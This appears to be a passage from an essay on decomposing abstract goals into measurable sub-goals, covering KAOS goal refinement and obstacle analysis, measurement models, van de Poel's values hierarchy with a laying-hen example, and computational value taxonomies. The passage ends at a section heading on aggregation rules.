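Ambiguous objectives require a decision before anyone can measure success, and Hofstede describes several ways to reach one. A higher authority can impose an objective, or the parties can negotiate one. An organisation can adopt a fixed rule, which may be basically arbitrary, or consult an expert, who has to be credible but need not be right. A crisis can also force a decision. The oil crisis of 1973–74 did so for an Alaskan oil project that the United States had delayed because conservation conflicted with the demand for energy.

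Once someone has decided what an abstract goal requires, people lower in the organisation may see only a clear objective. A prison guard told to prevent escapes can measure success without knowing that the director and the psychiatrists still disagree about what the prison is for. A travel assistant given four criteria for a restful holiday is in a similar position. The criteria are clear because someone chose them, but that doesn't show they were chosen well.

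### The argument that everything can be measured

Some people doubt that any important goal is beyond measurement. Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* (2007) is a well-known defence of this view. A simple version of the argument goes as follows:

1. If a goal matters, achieving it makes an observable difference.
2. Anything observable can be measured.
3. Therefore, every goal that matters can be measured.

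One objection to the first premise is that some goals matter even when nobody notices whether they have been achieved. For example, a woman may want her husband to be faithful even if she would never discover an affair and her marriage would look exactly the same to her either way.

A defender of the argument can reply that an affair leaves traces, such as messages, receipts and another person's memories, so the difference is observable even if the wife never observes it. This is a good reply, but it takes "observable" to mean that somebody could observe the difference in principle. A measurable goal needs a test that the people who have to judge it can use.

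A peacetime army is a harder case for the defender. Suppose the army exists to deter an attack, and no attack comes. The army has succeeded only if there would have been an attack without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. The defender can point to indirect evidence, such as the history of similar countries with weaker armies, or a hostile neighbour's secret plans revealed decades later. Such evidence can make deterrence seem more or less likely, but it may be too weak or too late to help the people setting this year's army budget.

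An objection to the second premise is that we can observe some things without a scale for them. A traveller can notice that she feels rested without being able to say how rested. The obvious reply is that a measurement doesn't need a fine scale. Even Hofstede, who takes "measurable" to mean "quantifiable", accepts scoring a planned event 1 if it took place and 0 if it didn't as a marginal case of measurement.

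A stronger reply is to define measurement as any observation that reduces uncertainty. This makes the second premise hard to deny, because observing something usually tells us at least a little about it, but it also weakens the conclusion. If a short survey raises our confidence from 50% to 60% that a training course worked, we have measured the course's success in this sense, but we would still be unwise to pass or fail it on that basis.

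The choice of scale can also change which system ranks higher. Li and colleagues note that one can describe a system's learnability by how easy it is to learn or by how many minutes of training it takes. Suppose one program takes 20 minutes to learn but feels difficult, while another takes 40 minutes and feels easy. The first ranks higher on training time and the second on ease, and more precise measurements would not show which scale the client should use. The defender can suggest asking the client, which is sensible if the client has a clear preference.

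When several people have a say and want different things, as in the prison, the defender can argue that they have more than one goal. "A well-run prison" might stand for few escapes, few former prisoners who commit new crimes, and low costs, all of which can be measured. I think this is the defender's best reply.

It is often good advice too, since people who disagree about a vague phrase may agree about what to count. But suppose the government has to choose between two plans for the prison, one with fewer escapes and the other with fewer new crimes after release. Measuring both outcomes does not show which plan is better overall. The government also has to decide how many new crimes it would accept to prevent one escape. A survey could show what the director, the psychiatrists and the public would each accept, but somebody would still have to decide whose answer counts.

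The argument is more convincing as advice about where to start. Anyone who calls a goal unmeasurable can ask what they would expect to see if an agent achieved it and if it failed. For a restful holiday, the answers might include sleeping through the night and not checking work email. Each answer is a possible sub-goal, but the designer still has to work out whether it is part of what "restful" means, a cause of rest, or only a sign of it.

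## Sub-goals that logically guarantee the goal

If engineers state a goal precisely enough, they can look for sub-goals that logically guarantee it. If an agent achieves those sub-goals, and certain facts about the world hold, then it must also have achieved the goal. Not every goal allows such a proof. For example, nobody can prove that a holiday is restful from its price, flights, hotel and cancellation terms.

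KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", is a requirements engineering method that uses this standard. *A KAOS Tutorial* (2007), published by Respect-IT, which sells software for the method, traces it to a 1990 collaboration between the University of Oregon and the University of Louvain. Van Lamsweerde, who developed KAOS at Louvain, used it to find the missing sub-goal about closed gates on the San Francisco railway.

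### All of the sub-goals, or any one alternative

In an AND-decomposition, achieving all the sub-goals is enough to achieve the parent goal, while in an OR-decomposition, achieving any one alternative is enough. In van Lamsweerde's example, a railway can avoid train collisions either by never letting two trains onto the same block (a section of track) at once, or by keeping each train far enough behind the one ahead to stop in time. An alternative can also be a set of sub-goals that the railway has to achieve together.

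An AND-decomposition whose sub-goals cover different cases can look like an OR-decomposition, which offers a choice between designs. Suppose a library wants to satisfy every request for a book. If a copy is on the shelf, the borrower should get it, and if there is none, a copy should become available within 15 days. The library needs both sub-goals because it can't choose which case will arise.

### The entailment condition

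Sub-goals rarely guarantee a goal by themselves. Keeping two trains off the same block prevents collisions only if no train sticks out into the next block. This is a domain assumption, a statement about the world that has to be true for the sub-goals to secure the parent goal. If *G₁* to *Gₙ* are the sub-goals, *Dom* is the set of domain assumptions and *G* is the parent goal, the condition for an AND-decomposition is:

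{*G₁*, …, *Gₙ*, *Dom*} ⊨ *G*

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". If everything on its left is true, the goal on its right must also be true.

Van Lamsweerde also requires the statements on the left to be consistent, because contradictory statements entail every conclusion. If one sub-goal required a train's doors to be always open and another required them to be always closed, the two together would entail that trains never collide.

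Sub-goals can pass this check and still conflict in some circumstances. Suppose a train's doors have to stay closed between stations and have to open when someone raises an alarm. The two sub-goals are consistent because the train can achieve both as long as nobody raises an alarm between stations. Engineers have to search separately for the condition that makes them incompatible, then decide which sub-goal takes priority.

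The set of sub-goals must also be minimal, meaning that removing any sub-goal would break the entailment. If a set already guarantees safe doors, adding "the seats are blue" produces a larger set that still entails the goal, but minimality rules it out. Van Lamsweerde's *Requirements Engineering* (2008) states this condition for sets of circumstances that would defeat a goal, but it works the same way for sub-goals.

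A minimal set of sub-goals can still be stricter than necessary. The sub-goal "the doors are always closed" entails the goal "the doors are closed whenever the train moves", and it is minimal because it is the only sub-goal, but no passenger could ever board. Van Lamsweerde has a stricter rule for the operations that carry out a goal, such as opening and closing the doors. Their specifications and the goal must entail each other. The goal doesn't entail "the doors are always closed", because a train that opens its doors while stopped at a platform also achieves the goal.

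### Testing whether a set of requirements is complete and relevant

The entailment condition provides two tests for a list of requirements. Van Lamsweerde credits both tests to a 1987 paper by K. Yue. The list is complete if, together with the domain assumptions, it entails every goal the engineers have identified. A requirement is relevant if the proof of at least one goal uses it.

Every sub-goal in a set can be relevant without the set being minimal. Suppose a railway requires the doors to be closed whenever the measured speed is not zero, and also whenever the wheels are turning. Each requirement can be used in a separate proof that the doors are closed on a moving train, so both are relevant. The set is not minimal, because the railway could drop either requirement and still prove the goal.

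A failed completeness test can show engineers what is missing. Take the goal that every train on one block eventually reaches the next block, with two sub-goals:

- if a train is on a block and the signal for the next block shows "go", the train eventually reaches the next block;
- if a train is on a block, the signal for the next block eventually shows "go".

These seem to be enough. Van Lamsweerde describes a tool that checks by searching for a counterexample, a sequence of events that makes this formula true:

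*G₁* ∧ *G₂* ∧ *Dom* ∧ ¬*G*

The tool finds a sequence in which the railway achieves both sub-goals and the assumptions hold, but the train never gets to the next block. The train backs out onto the previous block instead of waiting for the signal. When the signal shows "go", the train is no longer there, so the first sub-goal doesn't require it to move forward. The missing sub-goal is that a train waits on its block until it enters the next one.

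If the tool finds a counterexample, the sub-goals are not sufficient. But it searches only sequences up to a length the user sets, with trains and blocks the user selects, so finding no counterexample does not prove that the sub-goals are sufficient.

Both tests also depend on the list of goals. If nobody has written down that passengers must be able to leave a train in a fire, a set of requirements can be complete without providing for it. Respect-IT acknowledges this limit and recommends reviewing the goals with users and other experts to find missing ones.

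### The train doors and the speed sensor

The goal that a train's doors are closed whenever it moves shows what a proof can and cannot guarantee. Van Lamsweerde writes it as:

TrainMoving ⇒ DoorsClosed

The arrow means that at every moment, if the left side is true, so is the right side. The software cannot observe the train's movement or the doors directly. It works with two values: measuredSpeed, which a sensor supplies, and doorsState, which the software sets and the door motors are supposed to carry out. The sub-goal for the software can mention only these two values:

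measuredSpeed ≠ 0 ⇒ doorsState = 'closed'

Two domain assumptions connect them to the real train:

TrainMoving ⇔ measuredSpeed ≠ 0

DoorsClosed ⇔ doorsState = 'closed'

The double arrow means that both sides are true at the same moments. Van Lamsweerde writes out only the first assumption for this example, but the proof needs the second as well. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the train is moving at some moment.
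2. By the speed assumption, the measured speed is not zero.
3. By the sub-goal, the door state is 'closed'.
4. By the door assumption, the doors are closed.

The same reasoning works for any moment, so the doors are closed whenever the train moves.

The proof needs each assumption to hold in only one direction. For example, the sensor must give a nonzero reading whenever the train is moving, but it doesn't have to read zero whenever the train is stationary. If it reports a speed while the train is standing at a platform, the doors stay closed, which is safe but fails the separate goal of letting passengers out.

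Now suppose that the sensor breaks and reads zero while the train is travelling at 60 km/h, and the software opens the doors.

| Statement | True or false? |
|---|---|
| Sub-goal: if the measured speed is not zero, the door state is 'closed' | True, because the measured speed is zero |
| Speed assumption: the train is moving exactly when the measured speed is not zero | False |
| Door assumption: the doors are closed exactly when the door state is 'closed' | True |
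| Goal: if the train is moving, the doors are closed | False |

The proof is still valid, but it guarantees the goal only when the sub-goal and both assumptions are true, and here the speed assumption is false. The software meets its sub-goal, so it would pass any test of that sub-goal even while passengers stand beside an open door. Testing the software more thoroughly would not help, because the fault is in the sensor.

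How far someone can trust the proof therefore depends on how well they know that the assumptions hold. *Supporting the Systematic Goal Refinement in KAOS using the Six-Variable Model* (Ulfat-Bunyadi, Gol Mohammadi and Heisel, 2018) explains that KAOS distinguishes facts about the world, such as physical laws, from two kinds of assumption. An expectation is something a particular agent outside the software has to achieve, such as a sensor giving the right reading. A hypothesis needs to be true, but no agent is responsible for it.

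The speed assumption combines a fact with an expectation. A train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero, which nobody needs to check. The sensor is expected to read zero only when the speed is zero, but sensors break. Van Lamsweerde first lists the combined statement as a domain property, which makes it look as certain as the fact. Later in the same slides, he introduces separate accuracy goals for sensors and motors.

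An assumption can also fail when all the equipment works. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues describe a cruise control system that has to identify vehicles ahead in the same lane, but none of its sensors can observe a lane. Radar measures how far to one side another vehicle is, and other sensors record the car's own steering angle, wheel speed and rate of turn. The software uses these readings to predict the car's course and work out the other vehicle's position relative to that course. The system assumes that this relative position shows which lane the vehicle is in. That assumption can fail just before a bend, for example, when the car is still driving straight but the vehicle ahead has begun to turn. The software could then place that vehicle in the wrong lane even though every reading is correct.

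### Searching for false assumptions

Obstacle analysis is a systematic search for circumstances that would defeat a goal. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde explain in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* (2014) that it is needed because engineers often leave out requirements when they assume too little will go wrong.

Van Lamsweerde defines an obstacle *O* to a goal *G* by two conditions:

{*O*, *Dom*} ⊨ ¬*G*

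*Dom* ⊭ ¬*O*

An obstacle to a goal is a condition under which the goal fails and which the known properties of the domain do not rule out.

Engineers find obstacles by negating a goal and asking what could make the negation true. They then ask the same about each answer until they reach plausible causes that somebody could observe. Van Lamsweerde's example is an aircraft that should reverse the thrust of its engines exactly when it is moving on the runway. The designers break this goal into two statements: the thrust is reversed exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The goal may fail if either statement is false. The second is false if the aircraft is moving on the runway but its wheels are not turning, which can happen if the wheels are broken or not out, or if the aircraft is aquaplaning (sliding on a layer of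 water). Van Lamsweerde calls this the Warsaw obstacle, after a landing accident there.

After finding an obstacle, engineers can change the sub-goals to prevent it, limit the damage or restore the goal afterwards. They can also replace the assumption. For the aircraft, van Lamsweerde suggests sensing its weight instead of whether its wheels are turning. The new assumption is that the aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when the sensor detects its weight. Taken literally, this is false for a parked aircraft, so engineers have to check the new assumption for obstacles too.

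The same search works for the train doors. The speed assumption fails if the train moves while the sensor reads zero, perhaps because a cable is loose or the sensor rounds a very low speed down. The door assumption fails if the software has set the door state to 'closed' but a bag is holding a door open. A second speed sensor would protect against a loose cable if the software kept the doors closed unless both sensors read zero. The proof would then need only the assumption that at least one sensor detects the train's movement. This weaker assumption is safer, but a power failure affecting both sensors would still make it false.

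The definition of an obstacle has a weakness when an engineer mistakes an assumption for a fact. If *Dom* includes the statement that a moving train always produces a nonzero reading, the broken sensor's reading of zero on a moving train contradicts *Dom*. The broken sensor therefore fails the second condition and doesn't count as an obstacle. Van Lamsweerde's 2008 account lets engineers look for obstacles to "questionable" domain properties as well as to goals, but this solves the problem only if someone has thought to question the property.

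Obstacles also show how demanding entailment is. No sensor works all the time, so the speed assumption is strictly false of every real train over a long enough period. The railway can hope to know only that the assumption is almost always true. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2004 conference talk by van Lamsweerde, described a lack of simple and precise ways to reason about goals that a system can achieve only in a certain percentage of cases, a problem several industrial projects had run into.

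In the same talk, van Lamsweerde reported that a university spin-off had applied KAOS in about 20 industrial projects, most of which did not use formal proofs. The engineers still used common patterns of proof as informal guides, and he found that these patterns helped them notice missing goals. This is a developer's account of his own method, with no comparison group, but it suggests that asking what would complete a proof can help even when nobody writes the proof down.

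### Necessary and sufficient sub-goals

KAOS treats sub-goals as sufficient for the parent goal. Some designs for software agents treat them as necessary instead. *Specifying, validating and generating an agent behaviour using a Goal Decomposition Tree* (Simon, Mermet and colleagues, 2005) points out that in two earlier models a sub-goal is a logical consequence of its parent goal, so the agent cannot achieve the parent goal without achieving the sub-goal. The paper's own model treats sub-goals as sufficient, as KAOS does.

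Suppose a traveller in Paris wants to reach Lisbon by noon on Friday. Leaving Paris before noon on Friday is a necessary sub-goal. Boarding the seven o'clock direct flight and landing in Lisbon on that flight before noon are, together, sufficient. The same test results support different conclusions in the two cases:

| Result | If the sub-goals are jointly sufficient | If each sub-goal is necessary |
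|---|---|---|
| All pass | The goal is achieved, provided the assumptions hold | The goal may or may not be achieved |
| One fails | The goal may or may not be achieved | The goal is not achieved |

A traveller to Lisbon who misses the seven o'clock flight might still get there on a later one, and one who leaves Paris in time may still get stuck in Madrid.

Sufficient sub-goals also help explain a failure. If an agent has not achieved the parent goal, either a sub-goal was not met or a domain assumption must be false. On the train with the broken sensor, the doors were open even though the software had achieved its sub-goal. Investigators could conclude from this alone that one of the two assumptions was false.

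In an OR-decomposition, achieving any one sub-goal is enough to show that the agent has achieved the goal. If the agent achieves none of them, it may still have achieved the goal in another way, unless the sub-goals cover every way to achieve it.

People who judge work against a list of criteria often treat the list as both necessary and sufficient, so the work succeeds if it meets every criterion and fails otherwise. Necessity and sufficiency each need their own justification. Even if the four criteria for a restful holiday were sufficient, the one requiring direct flights might not be necessary, because a traveller could still rest well after changing flights once.

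Simon and colleagues avoid relying on sub-goals alone for the verdict. In their model, every goal in the hierarchy has its own satisfaction condition, a logical formula about variables that the agent maintains. To pursue a parent goal, the agent works through the sub-goals, and the procedure then returns the value of the parent goal's own condition. The sub-goals tell the agent what to do, and the parent goal has a separate test. (Their description of an AND-decomposition is stricter, and counts the parent goal as not achieved if either sub-goal fails.)

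The agent's variables, such as the train's speed reading or the Mars rover's beliefs about its own success, can be wrong. The condition can then be true even though the agent has not achieved the goal.

### Why an abstract goal does not fit into a proof

Simon and colleagues concede that writing a satisfaction condition for every goal may seem difficult, but say that in their experience even inexperienced designers learn quickly, though they offer no figures. They used the model, with a hierarchy of 16 goals, to specify the behaviour of prey in a predator-prey simulation, where conditions such as "the agent is at this location" are easy to write.

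Even a concrete goal can be ambiguous. Van Lamsweerde asks whether "doors closed while moving" means that the doors must be closed only while the train is moving or all the way from one station to the next. The proof above works for the first meaning but not the second, because when a train stops in a tunnel, its measured speed is zero and the software's sub-goal allows the doors to open. The engineers have to agree on a meaning before they can know whether their sub-goals are sufficient.

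Choosing between two meanings is not enough for "safe transportation", a goal higher in the same hierarchy, because van Lamsweerde classes it as a softgoal, which has no clear line between success and failure. Its sub-goals include closed doors, speed limits and at most one train on a block, but he does not claim that they logically guarantee it. He asks for complete AND-decompositions only of goals that are not soft.

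A designer can always force an abstract goal into a proof by adding a suitable assumption. For the holiday, it would be:

*If a trip costs at most 2,000 euros, involves no change of flights, has a room rated quiet and allows free cancellation, it is restful.*

With this assumption, the four criteria entail that the holiday is restful. The one-step proof is valid, but it gives the traveller no reason to believe the conclusion unless she already believes the assumption. Engineers can check the assumption about the train by comparing the sensor's readings with the train's actual speed. The designer can't check the assumption about the holiday in the same way because there is no separate test of restfulness to compare the four criteria with, which is why the criteria are used in the first place.

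## Sub-goals that interpret, cause or indicate the goal

When nobody can prove that a set of sub-goals secures the goal, the designer needs another reason for choosing them. The travel assistant's criterion that the hotel room is rated quiet depends on three such reasons:

- a good rating is a sign that the room is quiet;
- a quiet room helps the traveller to sleep well;
- sleeping well is part of what she means by a restful holiday.

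Any one of these links can fail while the others hold. The rating may be out of date because a bar has opened downstairs. The room may be quiet, but the traveller may lie awake with jet lag. Or she may sleep nine hours a night and still come home disappointed because her relatives came along and she mainly wanted a week away from them. The itinerary meets the criterion in all three cases, and a sound meter would detect only the first problem.

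### Meaning, cause and sign

A sub-goal interprets a goal if achieving it is part of what it means to achieve the goal. It causes the goal if it helps bring the goal about. It indicates the goal if it tends to be met when an agent has achieved the goal, but isn't part of the goal and doesn't help bring it about.

An interpretation fails when it differs from what the person meant or leaves some of it out. The designer has to ask the traveller what she meant and try her answers on particular cases, such as a week of perfect sleep with a work call every morning, because measuring hotel rooms can't settle this. Her first answers may be incomplete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, list three things that someone might want from a summer vacation: seeing a new part of the country, outdoor activities and keeping costs under control. A traveller could easily mention two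 of these and forget the third. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), the same researchers found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of categories or when someone warned them that objectives were missing.

A causal link fails when the effect does not follow. To find out whether quiet rooms improve sleep, a hotel could assign guests to quiet and noisy rooms at random and compare how well they sleep. If guests chose their own rooms, light sleepers would probably ask for the quiet ones and might sleep worse than other guests even there. The comparison would give an average effect, and this traveller might be an exception. A missing cause also doesn't show that the goal was missed, since she can sleep well in a noisy room with earplugs.

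A sign fails when it stops matching the thing it indicates. The booking site could check its ratings by putting sound meters in a sample of rooms, because quietness can be measured directly. A designer cannot measure restfulness directly, and can only compare one sign of it with others.

Signs are also poor targets for an agent to pursue directly. Suppose that travellers who feel rested stop checking their work email. An assistant could stop a traveller from checking hers by booking a hotel without internet access, but she might spend the week worrying about her unread messages.

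The same sub-goal can relate to the goal differently for different people. One traveller may think of rest as being unreachable by the office, so ignoring her email is part of her goal. Another may find that reading email keeps her tense, so avoiding it causes rest. A third may forget about email once she has relaxed, so ignoring it is a sign of rest. Booking the hotel without internet gives the first traveller some of what she wants and probably helps the second, but it does nothing for the third.

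### Constructs made up of their indicators, and constructs that produce them

Social scientists face a similar problem when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as a personality trait. They call it a construct and measure it through things they can observe, called indicators. Measurement theory has two models of how a construct is related to its indicators.

In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct. Socio-economic status is a common example, with income, education and occupation as its indicators. If *x₁* to *xₙ* are the indicators and *w₁* to *wₙ* are their weights, then:

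construct = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ* + error

In a reflective model, the construct produces the indicators. An outgoing person tends to say that she enjoys parties and that she talks to strangers, because she is outgoing. Each indicator has its own equation, where *λᵢ* shows how strongly it responds to the construct:

*xᵢ* = *λᵢ* × construct + error

Reflective indicators should rise and fall together because they have a common source, so one that doesn't correlate with the rest is suspect. Formative indicators need not correlate. For example, a pay rise increases someone's socio-economic status without changing her education. Removing income from socio-economic status also changes what the term covers, whereas removing one of twenty questions from a questionnaire on being outgoing only makes it slightly less precise.

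The assistant's criteria for a holiday are closer to the formative model. Cheap trips won't necessarily have quiet rooms, and quiet rooms may well cost more. A designer who treated the criteria as reflective might discard the quiet-room criterion because it didn't correlate with price. Signs of rest after the holiday, however, should agree with each other. If the traveller reports feeling rested but sleeps badly and snaps at her colleagues, at least one of these signs is misleading.

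Parts of a goal's meaning and causes of the goal both fit the formative equation, because changing either kind of sub-goal changes the goal. A designer therefore can't use the equation to decide whether to defend a sub-goal by argument or by experiment, but can use it to decide whether an agent should act on the sub-goal. Training someone to say that she enjoys parties, for example, does not make her outgoing, because what she says only indicates the trait.

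### Values, norms and design requirements

Engineers who design for moral values such as privacy or safety have to turn these abstract values into something they can build. In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed a tool for this called the values hierarchy. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels. Values, at the top, are the most general descriptions of what is morally valuable. Norms, in the middle, state what it means to respect or strive for a value in a particular context. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough to guide the designer.

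Moving down the hierarchy is called specification. It adds content, so the lower level cannot be deduced from the one above. For example, "a building should be beautiful" does not entail "a building should follow the classical style". Someone has to supply the preference for classicism, and another architect could reject it without rejecting beauty. Specification usually requires knowledge of the context.

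To move up from a requirement to a value, the designer asks why people strive for what is required. This is close to the "why?" question in requirements engineering, and it can uncover values that nobody wrote down. People may strive for something for the sake of a value because it is part of what the value means, because it causes the value, or because it is a sign of it, so meeting a requirement doesn't always help to prove that the goal behind it has been met.

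Knowing the purpose of a requirement helps an agent find an alternative when it can't meet the requirement. Suppose two travellers ask for a quiet hotel, one to sleep and the other to write a novel. If every quiet hotel is full, earplugs may be enough for the sleeper, while the writer might prefer a noisy hotel near a library. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring what people want from their behaviour, for losing this kind of information. The method usually represents a person's values as a single score for each outcome, which can show that both travellers value quiet hotels but not the hierarchy of values that explains why.

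Van de Poel's 2013 proposal includes conditions for an adequate specification. A norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A design requirement should be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions would achieve the aim. In lecture slides also titled *Design for values*, van de Poel gives the overall test as whether meeting the requirements counts as an instance of respecting the value. This is a weaker condition than guaranteeing the value, and people have to judge whether it is met.

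### How much space a hen needs

Housing for laying hens is one of his main examples. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports a lecture in which he worked through it:

- **Value:** animal welfare.
- **Norms:** a hen should have enough living space, and there should be laying nests.
- **Requirements for living space:** at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the floor.

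An inspector can check the requirements with a tape measure. A cage measuring 50 by 45 cm has a floor of 2,250 cm², which is just enough for five hens. With a sixth hen, each has 375 cm² and the cage fails. To meet the other requirement, the cage has to be 40 cm high over about 1,463 cm² of its floor.

The norm about space is an appropriate response to animal welfare, because a hen with too little room can hardly move. It is not sufficient, because a large cage without a nest gives her nowhere suitable to lay. Adding the norm about nests fixes this omission but doesn't show that there are no others.

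Later rules suggest that there were. According to the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, the European Union has banned conventional battery cages since 2012. Its rules permit "enriched" cages, which give each hen 600 cm² of usable space and include a nest, perches and litter. Cage-free systems must provide at least 1,111 cm² per hen, or nine birds per square metre. The 450 cm² in the lecture is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and 600 cm² is slightly less than a full sheet.

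None of these figures can be derived from the word "welfare" alone, so the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, publishes reasons for many of its standards on laying hens, generally including those that go beyond the law and could have been set at a range of levels. A farmer who thinks a figure is wrong can then dispute the evidence behind it. Blokhuis and Metz (1992) also make the intermediate steps explicit in *Integration of animal welfare into housing systems for laying hens*. They first define welfare, then identify parameters for it, and then consider requirements for housing.

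A figure can also serve more than one value. Rules on poultry often take account of food safety, meat quality, the environment and the economy as well as the birds' welfare. Welfare explains why there is a minimum area per hen, but the price of eggs may explain why it is 450 cm² and not 900.

The link between a requirement and welfare also depends on what welfare is. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have defined it as the fulfilment of the needs that hens have in natural circumstances. Nesting is then part of welfare, and a hen who can't nest is worse off by definition. On another conception, welfare is how hens feel. A nest is then at most a cause of welfare, and researchers have to find out whether hens with nests feel better. They might do this by measuring stress, which is a sign of how a hen feels.

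Both conceptions are open to dispute, since what hens do in nature may not be good for them, and a hen can show few signs of stress without having a good life. The lecture report proposes adding a fourth level to the hierarchy, between values and norms, where designers would write down which conception they have chosen. This is useful because two designers can otherwise put the same word at the top of their hierarchies and mean different things by it.

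### When competent designers disagree

Privacy shows how far apart such designers can end up. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of it and what each would mean for a health app:

| Privacy means | The app should |
|---|---|
| Secrecy: others do not know the information | Collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously where it can and delete it after a time |
| Control: people decide what to share, with whom and why | Let users make and change these decisions, and keep a record of them |
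| Contextual integrity: data goes only where sharing it is appropriate | Regulate the flow of data by rules set in advance, for example so that it reaches a doctor but not an employer |

Each list is a reasonable specification, but an app can satisfy one and fail another. For example, an app that stores almost nothing may give its users no say over what it does store. This supports an objection to the whole approach. If equally competent designers can derive different requirements from the same value, meeting one designer's requirements doesn't show that an app respects privacy.

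Audience members at the Delft lecture raised a similar problem, which is that stakeholders can draw up very different hierarchies. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, the speaker replied that people can also use the hierarchies to find out where they disagree. Two people might have different conceptions of privacy, or share a conception but disagree about how long an app should keep data. Others may agree on both points but differ on how much privacy to give up for better medical care. Each kind of disagreement needs a different conversation. The speaker also points out in his 2024 chapter that people may accept the same design requirements for different reasons. Someone who wants secrecy and someone who wants control might both accept a button that deletes all of a user's data.

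The reply makes disagreement easier to handle but doesn't answer the objection. Setting out three conceptions doesn't show which one the app ought to follow, and a requirement that people agree on may reflect their bargaining power. Van de Poel himself warns that a negotiated compromise can neglect marginalised groups and future generations.

Designers who can choose how to specify a value may be tempted to pick the specification that avoids conflict with their other aims. In van de Poel's slides, a designer wants an algorithm to respect privacy and to be explainable. These aims may conflict if privacy means collecting no personal information, but not if it means collecting information with consent. The second specification may be adequate, but the designer now has a reason to prefer it that has nothing to do with privacy. The slides list the unacceptable relaxation of values as a risk of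 resolving conflicts this way.

Designers can also agree completely about a value but choose a requirement that fails to achieve it. Someone at the lecture mentioned efficient light bulbs, which use less electricity but have not saved as much as people expected, because households began using more lamps in more places. Everyone could agree that sustainability includes using less energy and still be wrong about what people would do with cheaper light, a mistake that only observation could correct.

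### Natural, constructed and proxy measures

Once designers have decided what a goal involves, they still need to choose a measure for it, which decision analysts call an attribute. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, distinguish natural, proxy and constructed attributes.

A natural measure is one that people already use and understand in the same way, such as euros for the cost of a holiday. A constructed measure is a scale that somebody makes for the purpose because no natural one exists. For a restful day, the scale might be:

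- 0: the traveller spends most of the day working or in transit;
- 1: she has at least four hours free, with interruptions;
- 2: she has the whole day free.

The hotel's quiet rating is a proxy, since it measures only indirectly how well the traveller will sleep.

A constructed scale has an interpretation of the goal built into it. The scale above treats rest as free time, so a traveller who rests by taking busy walking tours would score 0 or 1 every day, however carefully someone applied it. A proxy measures a cause or sign of the goal, so its users need evidence that it is linked to the goal.

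Keeney and Gregory ask whether a measure is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Floor area per hen illustrates what each test involves:

- **Unambiguous:** the figure should correspond clearly to what the hens get. It does so only if everyone agrees on which parts of the floor count, which is presumably why the European figure for enriched cages refers to "usable" space.
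- **Comprehensive:** the measure should cover the full range of results that matter for the objective. Floor area leaves out height, so the designers needed another requirement.
- **Direct:** the measure should describe the result people care about. Floor area does this for living space but not for welfare.
- **Operational:** people should be able to get the information with reasonable effort and use it to weigh one option against another. A tape measure and a count of the hens are enough.
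- **Understandable:** farmers, inspectors and shoppers should all be able to see what the figure means.

A measure of stress hormones would be more direct for someone who thinks welfare is a matter of feelings, though it would still only indicate welfare. It would also be harder to collect, and few shoppers could interpret it. Designers often have to give up some directness to get a measure they can use. Directness also depends on the goal, so a measure that is direct for a norm can be a proxy for the value the norm serves.

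### A taxonomy of values for computers

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) proposes a taxonomy of values that computers can process and reason about. It has two types of node. Label nodes hold abstract concepts such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Property nodes hold statements that a program can verify, and they can appear only at the bottom. Each arrow links a more general concept to a more specific one. A concept can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can come under both "social justice" and "equality".

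One example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who asked for help and never offered it. A community supporting older people rejected this definition, since many older people need help and can't volunteer. It understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy includes both meanings under "fairness", and a community can switch off a property by setting its importance to zero.

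The community members agree on the abstract concepts, but engineers have to write the properties. A concept can be in the taxonomy before it has a property. For example, nobody has yet specified how a program would check "fair reward".

Osman and d'Inverno also show how a property might change with experience. Suppose the app compares how often a member asks for help with how often others choose her to give it. A member who often volunteers but is never chosen would be unable to ask for help. The engineers could then add a property that counts her offers instead, which treats fairness as willingness to help rather than help given. Offers are easier to fake than completed tasks, since a member can choose to volunteer only for tasks she expects someone else to get.

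Every arrow in the taxonomy stands for an interpretation, so the taxonomy does not mark causes and signs separately. In a later summary, Osman describes property nodes as defining how a value may be both interpreted and assessed. This is convenient for a program, but it makes it hard to tell a property that states what fairness is from one that only tends to accompany it. The taxonomy still lets people see and dispute the properties. Osman and d'Inverno report in their longer paper, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia had very different values, so they do not expect one taxonomy to suit everybody.

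One of the properties in the 2023 paper contains what looks like a slip. Balanced give and take is supposed to mean that a member doesn't ask for more help than she offers, but the printed formula is:

requests / offers > 1

A member satisfies this only if she asks for help more often than she offers it. The scoring rule has the same problem, because it gives positive scores to ratios above 1, scaled by the largest ratio the engineers allow, and negative scores to ratios below 1. If that maximum is 9, a member who makes ten requests and two offers scores 0.5, while one who makes two requests and ten offers scores −0.8. A program could calculate both scores correctly and still reward the behaviour that the single mothers wanted to prevent.

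Reversing the inequality and the scoring would fix the slip, but the property would still count all offers equally, whether they are to lend some chairs or to take over someone's shift at work.

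## Combining the verdicts on the parts into one verdict

Suppose the travel assistant finds an itinerary that is within budget, has direct flights and allows free cancellation, but the hotel room is rated noisy. The itinerary meets three of the four criteria for a restful holiday. To decide whether to recommend it, the assistant needs an aggregation rule, which turns verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the parent goal. Two people who agree on the criteria and on whether each is met can still disagree about the itinerary if they use different rules.

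### The main aggregation rules

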